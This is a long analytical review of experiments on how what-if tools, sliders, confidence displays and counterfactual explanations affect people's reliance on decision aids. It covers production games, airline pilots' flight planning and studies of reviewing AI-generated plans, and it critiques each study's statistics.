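Davis and Kottemann's explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued in 1975 that people become overconfident of success when a situation that depends at least partly on chance has features they associate with skill. One of these features is active involvement. When skill matters, people who take a more active part usually have more control over the result, and they may still feel in control when the result depends on luck. Langer called these inflated expectations an illusion of control.

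The idea of an illusion of control doesn't transfer perfectly from games of chance to factory planning. A planner's decisions do affect costs, so feeling in control isn't in itself an illusion. To show an illusion, a researcher has to compare what people expect or believe with how well they did, as the production experiments did. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2020) examines whether choosing causes the original effect at all. It is safest to use the term for the gap between belief and performance and leave its cause open.

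In *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis*, Davis, Kotteman and colleagues (1996) proposed an experiment to find the cause of this overconfidence. Typing scenarios into a model might make people feel involved and so more confident. Alternatively, seeing many simulated results, some of them good, might make success easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. The experiment would give everyone the same ten scenarios and independently vary whether people typed them in and whether they saw the predicted results. If involvement was the cause, people who typed would be more confident even when they saw no results. If ease of imagining was the cause, people who saw results would be more confident even if they typed nothing.

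The answer matters for the choice between sliders and a printed sensitivity report. Both show the user a range of results, but only sliders make the user enter the assumptions. A printed report avoids the problem if typing in assumptions inflates confidence, but it may be just as bad if seeing good results does. The proposal described questionnaires to measure confidence but no measure of how good people's decisions were. Seeing ten results gives people real information, which would justify some increase in confidence, and the questionnaires alone couldn't separate the justified increase from the excess.

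*Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo, 1998) reports a laboratory experiment in which people expected more success when they had actively helped build the model and enter data, and also when they were familiar with the decision and with running the model. Their performance did not vary in the same way. People with higher expectations were more satisfied, in a better mood, and less inclined to think further before making the final decision.

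They were also more likely to want to refine their existing model and less likely to want to build another. This fits the worry that people who probe an aid will keep adjusting its inputs and never question its structure. An owner might, for example, try several more values for the flood damage without asking whether floods also come up through the ground. However, Kahai and colleagues found only an association with what people said they would prefer to do. It would take a further experiment to show that higher confidence makes people overlook a faulty model.

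Having a what-if tool doesn't always make people more confident. *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence* describes an experiment in which people managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, half of them with an optional what-if tool. Having the tool generally made no significant difference to performance or confidence. But the best and worst performers in the what-if group were both significantly more confident than their counterparts without it. The best performers had some reason to be more confident, but the worst did not. Confidence was most dangerous for the worst performers, and an average for the whole group would hide how confident they were.

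### Experiments that found a benefit

Other researchers have found that these tools improve decisions. Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988), in *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, followed teams of three students who ran a company in a business game for eight weeks. Teams in one section of the course had a computer-based aid, and teams in another did not. The teams with the aid made significantly more effective decisions. They took longer at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week. They also reported more confidence, but not significantly more. This clear gain in performance without a clear gain in confidence is the reverse of the pattern in the production experiments. However, the two course sections may have differed in other ways.

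In *Individual-Differences in the Use of Decision Support Aids*, Benbasat and Dexter (1982) used a multi-period production game to compare people who tend to think analytically with people who don't. Half of each group had an aid. The results suggested that a suitable aid can make up for a mismatch between how a person thinks and what the task requires. An average over all users could therefore hide a real benefit for those who need the most help.

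A business game similar to the one in Sharda's study gave a less favourable result. In *The Impact of Decision Support Systems*, Affisco and Chanin (1989) studied 20 teams of business students who made about 35 decisions per quarter. After four quarters, half the teams began using a set of eight spreadsheet modules. These teams improved more than the others on three of seven financial measures and less on the other four. None of these differences was significant, nor was the difference in confidence.

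The spreadsheets may have failed for practical reasons. Each team had only about 30 minutes with a computer per session and spent much of it on the mechanics of the software. The students had to trust the results without an explanation of the models or of how sensitive the results were. Affisco and Chanin also couldn't prevent the other teams from using computers outside class. A follow-up paper, which adds "Revisited" to the title *The Impact of Decision Support Systems*, used only two modules, both for production. This time the aided teams did better on manufacturing costs and a related measure of earnings in the second year of play. Two of the unaided teams turned out after the game to have built informal aids of their own.

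#### A more recent production experiment

Nadj, Maedche and Schieder (2020) give the clearest recent evidence of a benefit in *The effect of interactive analytical dashboard features on situation awareness*. They asked 83 graduate students to plan four weeks of production at an imaginary bicycle company. The students had to meet customer demand with a limited supply of components, such as handlebars and tyres, and earn as much revenue as they could. Each student made one plan with an ordinary interactive display and another with a what-if chart added. The chart turned red as soon as a plan needed more or less of a component than was available, and it showed the difference.

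The students made an average of 2.18 errors per plan with the chart and 2.82 without it, a reduction of nearly a quarter, although Nadj and colleagues class the effect as small. The students did not find planning with the chart significantly more or less demanding.

But students knew less about the current situation when they had the chart. Four times during each plan, the screen went blank and they had to answer three questions about it, such as what would happen to deliveries if a certain machine broke down. They answered fewer of these correctly with the chart, and eye-tracking showed they spent less time looking at the underlying information. In both conditions, students who answered more questions correctly tended to make fewer errors. The chart thus improved the plans while reducing a kind of knowledge that normally goes with good planning.

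Nadj and colleagues reasonably worry that people in this position will be slow to notice when the model is wrong, but their experiment didn't test this. The only restriction on the plan was a shortage of components, which the chart covered. If one supplier had been about to go bankrupt and the chart had not accounted for it, the experiment would have shown whether the students with the chart were slower to react.

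Their review of earlier work also wrongly lists the 1991 study by Davis, Kottemann and Remus among those in which people did better without what-if analysis. The study's abstract reports that the tool helped about half of the participants and harmed the rest.

### Why the results differ

A likely reason is that the tools differ in how closely the displayed result matches the user's goal. The bicycle chart showed at once whether a plan broke a rule, and Nadj and colleagues measured performance by the number of errors. In the factory, the tool showed the cost of one period, but the planner had to minimise the cost over 24 periods. The follow-up to Affisco and Chanin's experiment also supports this explanation, since modules designed for production decisions improved manufacturing costs. A direct test would show some factory planners the cost of one period and others the forecast cost of the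 whole plan.

Practice may also matter. Sharda's teams had eight weeks and became as fast as the unaided teams after three, whereas Affisco and Chanin's students were still struggling with the software. But practising with a misleading display may make people faster without making their choices less short-sighted.

More computing power doesn't seem to be enough to improve decisions. Todd and Benbasat (1992) observed in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* that designers had assumed people would use it to analyse problems in more depth and so decide better, but experiments had not supported this. The bicycle planners, for example, looked at less information when they had the chart, and their plans still improved. They seem to have used the chart to save themselves work, which is sensible as long as the chart is right.

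#### Adding guidance or feedback

If people misuse a what-if tool because they don't know what to try, guidance should help. Affisco and Chanin describe an experiment by Cats-Baril and Huber in which students planned their careers. Students who were given heuristics, or rules of thumb, performed better, and it made no difference whether the heuristics came on paper or by computer. The 22 graduate students in *An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment* also made better production decisions when the system summarised the data with simple statistics, so an aid that does this may not need interactive controls such as sliders.

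Feedback is less dependable. *Determinants of feedback effectiveness in production planning* reports four experiments in which people planned production repeatedly and received different kinds of feedback on the outcomes. The feedback did not always help, and its value depended on people's knowledge and problem-solving ability. This is consistent with Davis and Kottemann's first experiment, in which most of the managers who had done worse with the tool still believed in it after seeing their results. A planner can see from the total cost for 24 periods that something went wrong, but not which decision caused it. A planner who hired 100 people in the tenth period might blame that decision, when the real mistake was hiring nobody in the previous nine.

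### Trying out decisions and testing assumptions

The factory planners mostly used what-if analysis to test decisions. They entered a number of workers and read off a cost, taking the cost formula as given. In the flood case, this is like comparing "buy" with "do not buy", rather than replacing 1,000 with 600 because some of the stock is upstairs. The planners also had no recommendation to accept or reject, apart from the rule in Davis and Kottemann's second experiment. The experiments therefore can't show whether probing helps people to catch an aid's errors.

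The finding about confidence is the most likely to carry over, because a person who moves sliders is also entering figures and watching results. But testing an assumption can also give people a reason to be less confident, as when an owner finds that a plausible damage figure reverses the advice. A planner looking for the cheapest option doesn't get that reason in the same way. We can't tell from the production experiments which effect would be larger.

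Users who probe an aid can fall into a trap much like the one in the factory task. Suppose that the flood barrier lasts 20 years, but a badly designed aid compares its full price of 60 with the expected saving in the first year alone, which is about 4. The aid recommends against buying, and its advice will stay the same whatever plausible flood chance or damage figure the owner tries, because the damage would have to be 15 times as large, or £15 million, to reverse it. The advice looks extremely robust but is wrong, and an owner who has spent an hour testing it may be harder to convince of the error than one who never used the sliders.

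## Experiments on probing an aid that is sometimes wrong

The factory planners could try out as many decisions as they liked, but they had hardly any advice to reject. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which thirty airline pilots had what-if tools and most could also get advice from the computer. Each pilot used one of three versions of a flight-planning program to solve four cases. In one case, the program favoured a poor route.

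Brittleness is an aid's tendency to give poor advice in situations its designers did not foresee. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, explain that the usual safeguard is to keep a person "in the loop". Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, consider some brittleness inevitable because every model simplifies the world. If so, it matters whether the person in the loop can recognise brittle advice, and whether what-if tools help them.

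### Three versions of a flight planner

All three versions showed a map of the United States with the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead. Pilots could draw a new route by clicking on waypoints, and the program worked out the arrival time, the fuel left on landing and the most economical altitudes. One group of ten had only this drawing tool. A second group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them. The third group had both tools, and the computer also proposed a route automatically at the start of each case, using the strictest limits (no turbulence and no rain).

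The pilots had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours and spent about half of the three-hour session learning the program. They thought aloud as they worked so the researchers could see how they reached their decisions.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose a final route that matched the computer's or, in Cases 2 and 4, passed the storm on the same side. The drawing group never saw the computer's route, so their figures show how often pilots made the same choice on their own.

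| | The computer's route | Drawing only | Could ask for a route | Given a route unasked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2 | Better than the alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4 | A matter of preference | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### When the computer's route was sound

In Case 2, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Oakland to Joliet. The southern storm looked smaller, but the aircraft would have met headwinds there. Four of the pilots who could only draw routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. The computer took the wind into account, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could use its routes went north.

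Case 1 showed a less obvious effect. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, and none of their routes was unreasonable. But of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 chose the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storm. Six of the ten who drew their own routes kept farther away. The groups' route choices differed statistically significantly (p < 0.004).

The pilots' comments suggest why. Those who drew their own route built it one leg at a time. At one waypoint they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or carry on around the storm, so they zoomed in on the map. They could then see how close the shorter path came to the storm, and some began to ask what would happen if the storm moved farther north than forecast. Most pilots who got a finished route from the computer looked at it on the national map, compared the time and fuel, and decided it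 looked fine. They had the same weather data, but nothing in the task made them look closely at that waypoint.

Layton and colleagues had made the same oversight. They expected the computer's suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty in general, but did not notice beforehand that uncertainty mattered in Case 1.

Case 4 had no clearly correct answer. Going north around a storm near Dallas saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north. Ten of the 30 pilots thought a southern route was worth the extra fuel and time. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Layton and colleagues concluded from this case that people should be able to explore alternatives even when the computer has a suggestion, because experienced pilots can weigh the same risk differently.

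### The case with the poor route

In Case 3, thunderstorms covered much of the way from Cheyenne to San Antonio. With the strictest limits, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might have grown and merged. It treated the forecast as certain, so a route that narrowly missed a forecast storm passed the same test as one that stayed well clear. A western route was better, and the computer suggested one if the pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain.

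The limits that seemed safest produced the riskier route, and pilots with the computer's tools could find the better one by changing two settings. Even so, four of the ten pilots who were shown the eastern route without asking chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who could only draw routes.

In a longer report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is right, but it compares four pilots with one. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time if the two designs were equally good. The acceptance rates alone are therefore weak evidence that the unasked proposal did harm.

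#### How the proposal changed the pilots' exploration

The think-aloud evidence is more informative, and it rules out the simplest explanation, that pilots accepted the poor route because they didn't consider any others. Nine of the ten pilots who received the proposal worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five in the drawing group and three in the group that could ask for a route (p < 0.022). The group that received the proposal also accepted the poor route most often.

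Several pilots in that group went wrong in the same way. They noted the computer's eastern route, then produced a western one by drawing it or relaxing the limits. When they checked the western route, they found moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight and rejected it. They had no third option in mind, so they went back to the eastern route. They showed no sign of considering that the storms beside it might move. One pilot who chose the eastern route this way said afterwards that he would prefer the western one.

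These pilots did probe, but they held the two routes to different standards. The pilots required the western route to be free of turbulence, but once it failed that test, they required only that the eastern route be available. An owner advised to buy the flood barrier could do the same. The owner might reject moving the stock upstairs because the stairs are narrow, then buy the barrier without asking whether water comes up through the floor.

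A pilot who had asked the computer for a route handled the same turbulence differently. He too saw the eastern suggestion first, but then drew a western route. When he found moderate turbulence on one leg, he raised the altitude there to avoid it. He then compared two western routes, studied how the weather was developing, and chose one of the routes. People who see the computer's suggestion first don't inevitably accept it, but trying to repair an alternative before rejecting that alternative may help.

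Drawing didn't protect everyone either. One pilot reached the eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, because he chose each waypoint by how far it was from the nearest storm and never compared whole routes. He also planned the early part of the flight while looking at the forecast, which showed storms south of Pueblo that were not on the current weather map. Another pilot in the drawing group flew east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to tell designers to avoid automation so that people stay involved.

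None of the program's what-if tools let pilots test the assumption that was wrong. Pilots could change the route, the altitude and the limits, but they couldn't move the forecast storm 50 miles and see which routes were still safe. They had to judge that from their own knowledge of Texan thunderstorms. The program could have helped by showing how far a storm would have to move to reach each route, which would be a kind of switching value.

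### Probing before or after the advice

The experiment with pilots gives only indirect support for the idea that people should explore a problem before they see advice. The drawing group never received advice, so their results can't show what people do when they explore first and then see a recommendation. The pilots who could ask for a route decided when to see one, but some asked after only a brief look at the weather. This group took the computer's route exactly as often in Case 1 as pilots who received it unasked, and almost as often in Case 3. The clearest contrast in the experiment is between building a route and judging a finished one.

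The team's later work gives some support for exploring first. In Hayes and colleagues' summary, brittle suggestions appeared to do less harm when people explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's solution. They didn't consider this settled, and made it one of the questions for their evaluation of Weasel, a program that helps military analysts work out what an enemy might do.

A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who share responsibility for planning and revising routes. The aim is to find out when the computer's suggestions affect their planning, for better or worse, and how the suggestions change their thinking. Repeating the experiment with dispatchers is a good way to check whether the effects are limited to pilots. But because the experiment has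 the same four cases, it again tests only one poor suggestion with one cause. Researchers need to vary the faults in the program as well as the participants to find out whether people are equally vulnerable to other faults.

There are good reasons to expect that it matters whether people see the computer's suggestion before or after choosing a route themselves. Someone who has already worked out a route knows why they chose it and will switch only if the suggestion is better, whereas someone who starts from the suggestion tends to keep it unless an alternative is better. The cognitive forcing experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which some people had to decide first, is consistent with this, but the physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues improved with AI in either order.

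Exploring first can also make people reject good advice. A pilot who had already planned a southern route in Case 2 would have had to abandon it to follow the computer's suggestion to go north. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they often rejected its correct answers. If an aid is usually right, the harm from people sticking to their own answers could easily outweigh any benefit from exploring first.

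#### Showing alternatives or criticising the user's plan

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm. Having to choose between them might lead the pilot to look at the weather more closely. They also suggest that the computer could warn pilots about routes that pass close to a developing storm, or not propose them at all. They add that pilots might consider only the routes on the screen and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that all the routes shown are poor.

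The computer could also wait until the user has a plan and then criticise it. According to Hayes and colleagues, the flight-planning team thought this might reduce the harm from brittle advice but did not test it. An advantage of criticism is that people must do some work before they see any advice. Their own plan also remains the default, and a correct criticism gives them something specific to check.

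But a critic that relied on the same model as the flight planner would have made the same mistake in Case 3. If it applied the strictest limits, it would have flagged turbulence on the western route and no problems on the eastern one. Pilots who had chosen well might then have changed their minds. To help in that case, the critic would need information the planner lacked, such as how often storms depart from their forecast paths.

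### Questions about an AI's plan

People now give AI systems longer tasks, and many of these systems first show a plan of the steps they will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan help people notice that it is faulty. They assigned each of 214 online participants to one of four conditions: naming an assumption behind the plan, answering a what-if question, doing both, or doing neither.

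Participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they read the source material, the AI's plan and the draft based on it, and rated how ready the work was. They then answered the questions for their condition, rated the work again and wrote feedback. Two plans were sound, one contained a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft. Ghosh and colleagues counted participants as over-reliant if they accepted a faulty plan or draft in their feedback.

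In the assumptions condition, participants chose a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed to include it. They could pick an answer from a list or write their own. In the what-if condition, they chose the step they thought most critical, then said how the result would change if that step failed or were different. Neither exercise had right or wrong answers.

These exercises differ from probing because nothing recalculated. A participant who wondered what would happen without a step had to imagine the new draft. With a live aid, they could remove the step and read the result, which would take less effort and might reveal something they hadn't imagined. The experiment is therefore a better test of which questions make people think critically than of whether sliders work.

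#### How firm is the advantage of naming assumptions?

Over-reliance was lowest among people who named assumptions and highest among those who answered what-if questions. This was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance between groups (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who named assumptions did not accept significantly fewer faulty plans than people who had no questions to answer. The headline result, that naming assumptions reduced over-reliance most, is correct as a ranking, but this test doesn't establish that naming assumptions is better than having no questions to answer.

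The test's p-value is also probably too small, because the test seems to treat answers from the same person as independent. The two groups had 95 people, each of whom reviewed three faulty plans, and the reported effect size (a Cramér's V of 0.19) fits a test on 285 separate answers. But someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss another.

A mixed-effects model deals with the problem by giving each participant their own baseline. Ghosh and colleagues fitted one to accuracy, which covers both catching errors in faulty work and accepting sound work. The results in their appendix are puzzling, because they reverse the order of the raw results:

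| | Rank in raw accuracy | Accuracy in the model | Accuracy if the scoring is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both exercises | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| Neither | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | 4th | 58% | 42% |

Ghosh and colleagues describe the model as consistent with the raw results, but in the printed version, naming assumptions is the worst of the four conditions. The model most likely has right and wrong answers swapped. That would explain why the order of the conditions is exactly reversed, and why accuracy is higher for the faulty plans in the model but lower for them in the raw data.

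If the scoring is reversed, the model implies that naming assumptions made the odds of an accurate response about 2.2 times as high as asking no questions did (p = 0.002 before correction for multiple comparisons). But the appendix gives a corrected p-value of 0.33 for the same comparison. The usual correction for four groups would raise 0.002 only to about 0.01, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Naming assumptions seems to have worked better than what-if questions in this experiment, but whether it worked better than asking no questions remains uncertain until somebody corrects or repeats the analysis.

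#### Why naming assumptions might work better

The exercise that asks what would happen if a step failed shows how important the step is, but not whether it is wrong, whereas the exercise that asks what the AI assumed gives the reader a claim to compare with the source. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one participant began with only a vague impression of the AI's draft. When asked what the AI had assumed, the participant went back to a step of the plan and realised that the AI seemed to assume access to information that the source did not contain.

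The conditions also differed in more mundane ways, any of which could have made the assumptions exercise more effective even if the two kinds of thinking are equally useful. An AI model wrote the suggested assumptions for each step, so those participants received specific ideas about what might be wrong, whereas the what-if questions came from a template. People in the assumptions condition examined more than one step on average, although they only had to examine one. Those in the what-if condition chose a single critical step, which was unlikely to be one of the irrelevant steps.

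Neither exercise was well suited to finding a missing step, because participants started from the steps that were there. Ghosh and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare types of error, so it can't show whether people overlooked missing steps more often than other errors.

Ghosh and colleagues say that users found what-if questions more helpful than naming assumptions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In the interviews, where people tried both, six preferred naming assumptions and four preferred what-if questions. The online participants rated doing both exercises significantly more helpful than doing either one alone, but doing both did not significantly reduce over-reliance compared with any other condition. The managers in Davis and Kottemann's factory experiment made a similar mistake when they credited the what-if tool with savings it had not produced.

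The most useful idea here for the designer of an aid with sliders may be to ask users a question before they move anything. The flood-barrier program could display the question "What does the damage figure assume about where you keep your stock?" Answering it gives an owner a reason to enter 600, whereas an owner who is free to move any slider may try a few values just to see what happens.

### Explanations that show what would change the result

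An aid can do some of the probing for users and report the results. A counterfactual explanation shows how the inputs would have to differ for the model to give a different result. A point counterfactual from the flood aid might show that the advice would be "do not buy" if the damage were 700. An interval counterfactual might show that the advice would be "do not buy" for any damage between 600 and 700. Intervals give users more information about how the model behaves, but the aid still chooses what to vary.

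Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested point and interval counterfactuals in an experiment with 236 online workers, who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. The counterfactuals described what would have to change for the model to predict a price €50,000 lower. One group received no explanation, another saw how much each feature of the house had contributed to the prediction, and the others received one of the two kinds of counterfactual.

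The experiment had three stages:

- In the first, participants saw the details of 20 houses along with the AI's predictions and explanations, and estimated the true prices.
- In the second, they saw 20 more houses without predictions, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict.
- In the third, they decided for each of 30 houses whether to use the AI's estimate or make their own. For half of these houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

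In the first stage, the interval group made significantly better price estimates than the group without explanations, though the improvement was small (about 0.16 on a standardised scale). The improvement from point counterfactuals (about 0.12, p = 0.079) and the smaller one from showing each feature's contribution (p = 0.163) were not significant.

Röber and colleagues write that their results clearly show the superiority of intervals over the other explanations. This overstates the result, because they also report no significant difference between the types of explanation. An effect of 0.16 that reaches significance and an effect of 0.12 that just misses it may well be the same size. The experiment shows that intervals were better than no explanation for this task, but not whether they were better than points.

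The second stage produced no significant differences. People who had seen 20 interval explanations were no better than the control group at anticipating the AI's prediction for a new house. They seem to have used the explanations to interpret individual predictions without learning much about the model that they could apply elsewhere. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few sessions with such explanations will teach users when to distrust an aid.

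In the third stage, when participants could see all the features of a house, only the interval group chose the AI's estimate more often than the control group did. This extra reliance was probably sensible on average, because participants tended to make larger errors with their own estimates than with the AI's. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, and they acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't establish whether the added trust was warranted.

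When some features were hidden, intervals made no detectable difference, and every group chose the AI more than half the time. Participants may have reasoned that they knew too little about the house to do better. Unlike an owner who knows about groundwater, they could not see the missing information themselves. To study omitted factors, researchers would have to show participants something important that the AI had not taken into account.

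Earlier evidence on point counterfactuals was mixed. Röber and colleagues cite several experiments in which these explanations improved people's performance, and others in which people liked them but did no better. They also cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing new ways to generate counterfactual explanations evaluate them with users. Designers therefore have many ways to calculate what would change a result, but little evidence about which ones help people make decisions.

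### Whether users could change what was wrong

The theory of sensitivity analysis suggests that probing should help most when the error is in an assumption users can change, and least when the aid has left something out. These experiments differ on that point.

| | What was wrong with the aid | Could users correct it and see a new result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight planning | It treated the forecast as certain | No, but other settings could produce a better route |
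| Reviewing AI plans | The plan had a wrong, missing or irrelevant step | No, though they could describe the error in their feedback |
| House prices | Its predictions were imperfect, but the researchers planted no particular error | No |

In the flight-planning case, the error lay outside the assumptions that pilots could change. Pilots could still use the tools to reach the western route, by changing the limits or drawing it, but the tools gave them no reason to prefer it. Their task was easier than that of an owner who can't find a good option at any setting, but harder than that of an owner who only has to replace 1,000 with 600. The pilots' results may therefore underestimate how much probing helps when the mistake is an ordinary wrong number.

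None of the three experiments includes that easier case, in which a user knows that a particular input is wrong, corrects it and sees a new recommendation at once. People build sliders mainly for this situation.

A single aid can have both kinds of error. Weasel displays some of its assumptions about the enemy as tick boxes, such as whether the enemy will defend every line of approach. If an analyst unticks a box, the program stops applying that assumption when it generates possible enemy plans. Hayes and colleagues designed it this way partly because they had seen experts become fixed on assumptions, often without stating them, and forget to question them when the situation changed. Visible tick boxes may well help with that. But Weasel looks only for the enemy plans that are most likely given the analyst's assumptions, not for unlikely plans that would be especially dangerous, so an analyst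 who tries every combination of boxes could still miss the most dangerous attack.

A direct test would therefore need both kinds of error in the same aid, and plenty of good advice. Some participants would use the flood-barrier program with sliders, and others would see the same recommendations without them. In some cases with wrong advice, a surveyor's letter would show that the damage figure was too high. In others, the letter would mention groundwater, which the program ignores. The researchers would record separately how often people accepted each kind of wrong advice and how often they rejected good advice.

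Experiments would need to report results separately for the two kinds of error, because sliders might make users less likely to accept one and more likely to accept the other. Suppose people without sliders accept 60% of wrong advice of either kind. With sliders, they accept only 30% of the advice based on a wrong damage figure, but 70% of the advice that ignores groundwater, because it looks robust at every setting they try. If both groups reject good advice equally often, the sliders reduce the number of bad decisions only when users can correct more than a quarter of the aid's errors.

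## Experiments on showing confidence and ranges

To use a slider, people must think of an assumption to test, choose a value for it and interpret the result. An aid can instead show its confidence or a range around its estimate, which users only have to read. Sliders are worth the extra effort only if they help people more than such a display does by itself.

### A confidence figure for each case

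McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that might show pilots which flights an aid has got wrong, which a single reliability figure can't do. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to help pilots detect and handle ice building up on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated figure for its confidence.

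The pilots who were shown the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working.

Stalls are a better measure than agreement with the aid, because the aid is meant to prevent them. But a pilot can avoid a stall either by accepting sound advice or by rejecting unsound advice, and a count of stalls doesn't separate the two. The reversals suggest that part of the benefit came from pilots abandoning a mistaken response. They could do this because the aircraft's behaviour gave them further evidence while they still had time to act. Someone who has bought a flood barrier has no similar chance to reverse the decision, so a confidence figure may help them less.

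### Why confidence has to be lower when the aid is wrong

Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and marks each recommendation as high or low confidence. Its users follow the high-confidence recommendations and make the other decisions themselves, getting 70% of those right. Their overall accuracy depends on how many of the aid's 20 errors are in high-confidence recommendations.

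| The aid's confidence | High-confidence cases (aid right) | Low-confidence cases (aid right) | Users' right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower when the aid is wrong | 60 (57) | 40 (23) | 85 |
| Nearly always high | 90 (75) | 10 (5) | 82 |
| Unrelated to errors | 60 (48) | 40 (32) | 76 |
| Higher when the aid is wrong | 60 (44) | 40 (36) | 72 |

Always following the aid would give 80, so the display helps in the first two rows and does harm in the last two, even though users behave the same way in every row. As in the earlier model of a hundred decisions, users gain only if they are more accurate than the aid on the doubtful cases, but here the aid selects those cases.

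An omitted factor could produce the situation in the last row. For example, a flood program that leaves out groundwater might be most confident at sites with long river records, including sites where much of the water comes up through the ground.

An overconfident aid, like the one in the second row, can also have a worse effect than the table suggests. It prints "95%" beside 90 recommendations, of which only 75 are right. Suppose that, without confidence figures, users would catch four of those 15 errors, reject no good advice, and follow the aid everywhere else. They would then get 84 right. If they stop looking for errors because they see "95%", their total falls to 82.

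The designer could fix the calibration by printing "83%" instead, since 75 is 83% of 90. This might keep users looking for errors, but the aid could show them where to look only if it had better information about its errors and could move more of them into the low-confidence group.

### Stated confidence compared with other designs

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six features added to an AI's advice on planning meals for people with diabetes. They assigned 108 people to six groups of 18, one for each feature. One group saw the AI's confidence next to their own. The others had a text explanation, a visual explanation, a way to enter their own confidence, questions from the AI about its suggestion, or a chart of how well they and the AI had performed so far. For each of 20 questions, participants answered alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with the added feature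 as well.

Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence (p = 0.004). As with the explanations of house prices, this doesn't establish that the design worked better than the others. Participants also saw each question three times in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition. A group that answered three times without any added feature would have shown how much repetition contributed.

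The results for the other designs are harder to interpret. According to the paper's summary, text explanations significantly improved accuracy, but the results section attributes that improvement to visual explanations (p = 0.018) and then lists visual explanations among the designs with no significant effect. The summary also counts the performance chart as a success, although its p-value for accuracy was 0.092. The confidence result is the same in both sections.

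Chen and colleagues suggest that confidence figures work because they give people little to process. On their index of information load, confidence figures scored 0.602 and the AI's questions scored 1.965. The performance chart also scored 0.602 but did not clearly improve accuracy, so a light load can't be the whole explanation.

They also counted how people's answers changed after advice, across all six groups:

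| Participant's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before and after | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right before, wrong after | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong before, right after | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong before and after | 281 | 264 |

When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up in 94 of 203 cases (46%), an over-reliance that Chen and colleagues emphasise. When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer adopted the correct one in only 200 of 481 cases (42%). The counts imply that the AI alone was right 77.5% of the time, while people's accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%. As with the physicians who used CORA, rejecting good advice reduced their accuracy more than accepting bad advice did.

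Since these counts combine the six designs, they can't show whether seeing the AI's confidence helped people tell good advice from bad or just made them accept more of both.

### Ranges that made choices less accurate

Ranges drawn on a chart can hinder people as well as help them. In *Impact of uncertainty visualizations on multi-criteria decision-making*, Newendorp (2024) asked people to make 12 choices between two products for an imaginary shop, with 45 seconds for each. A chart showed each product's scores for timing, cost, demand and quality, and whether each criterion was of low, medium or high importance to the shop.

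Each participant saw one of six combinations of chart and recommendation. The chart showed either single scores or ranges, which the training described as 95% confidence intervals. Participants saw either no recommendation, a basic one with the products' overall scores, or a detailed one that also described the sources of uncertainty.

People chose the better product 82.3% of the time with single scores and 71.4% with ranges. With ranges, they also took about a second and a half longer and were slightly less confident (3.42 versus 3.60 on a five-point scale).

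#### How a choice counted as correct

The correct product was the one with the higher overall score on this formula:

overall score = sum of [score × share of total importance ÷ (1 + uncertainty)]

A criterion score of 80 with 20% uncertainty therefore counts as only 66.7 before weighting by importance. In Newendorp's worked example, product A scores 70.2 and product B 65.1. Without the discount for uncertainty, they score about 76.5 and 72.4, so A is still ahead. Removing uncertainty from the formula did not change which product scored higher in any of the 12 choices.

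Participants therefore didn't need the ranges to pick the product that the formula ranked highest. A perfect user would have scored 100% with either chart. The 11-point drop is a fair measure of how much ranges can lower the scores of people who are in a hurry and don't need them, but it doesn't show what happens when the ranges should change the choice.

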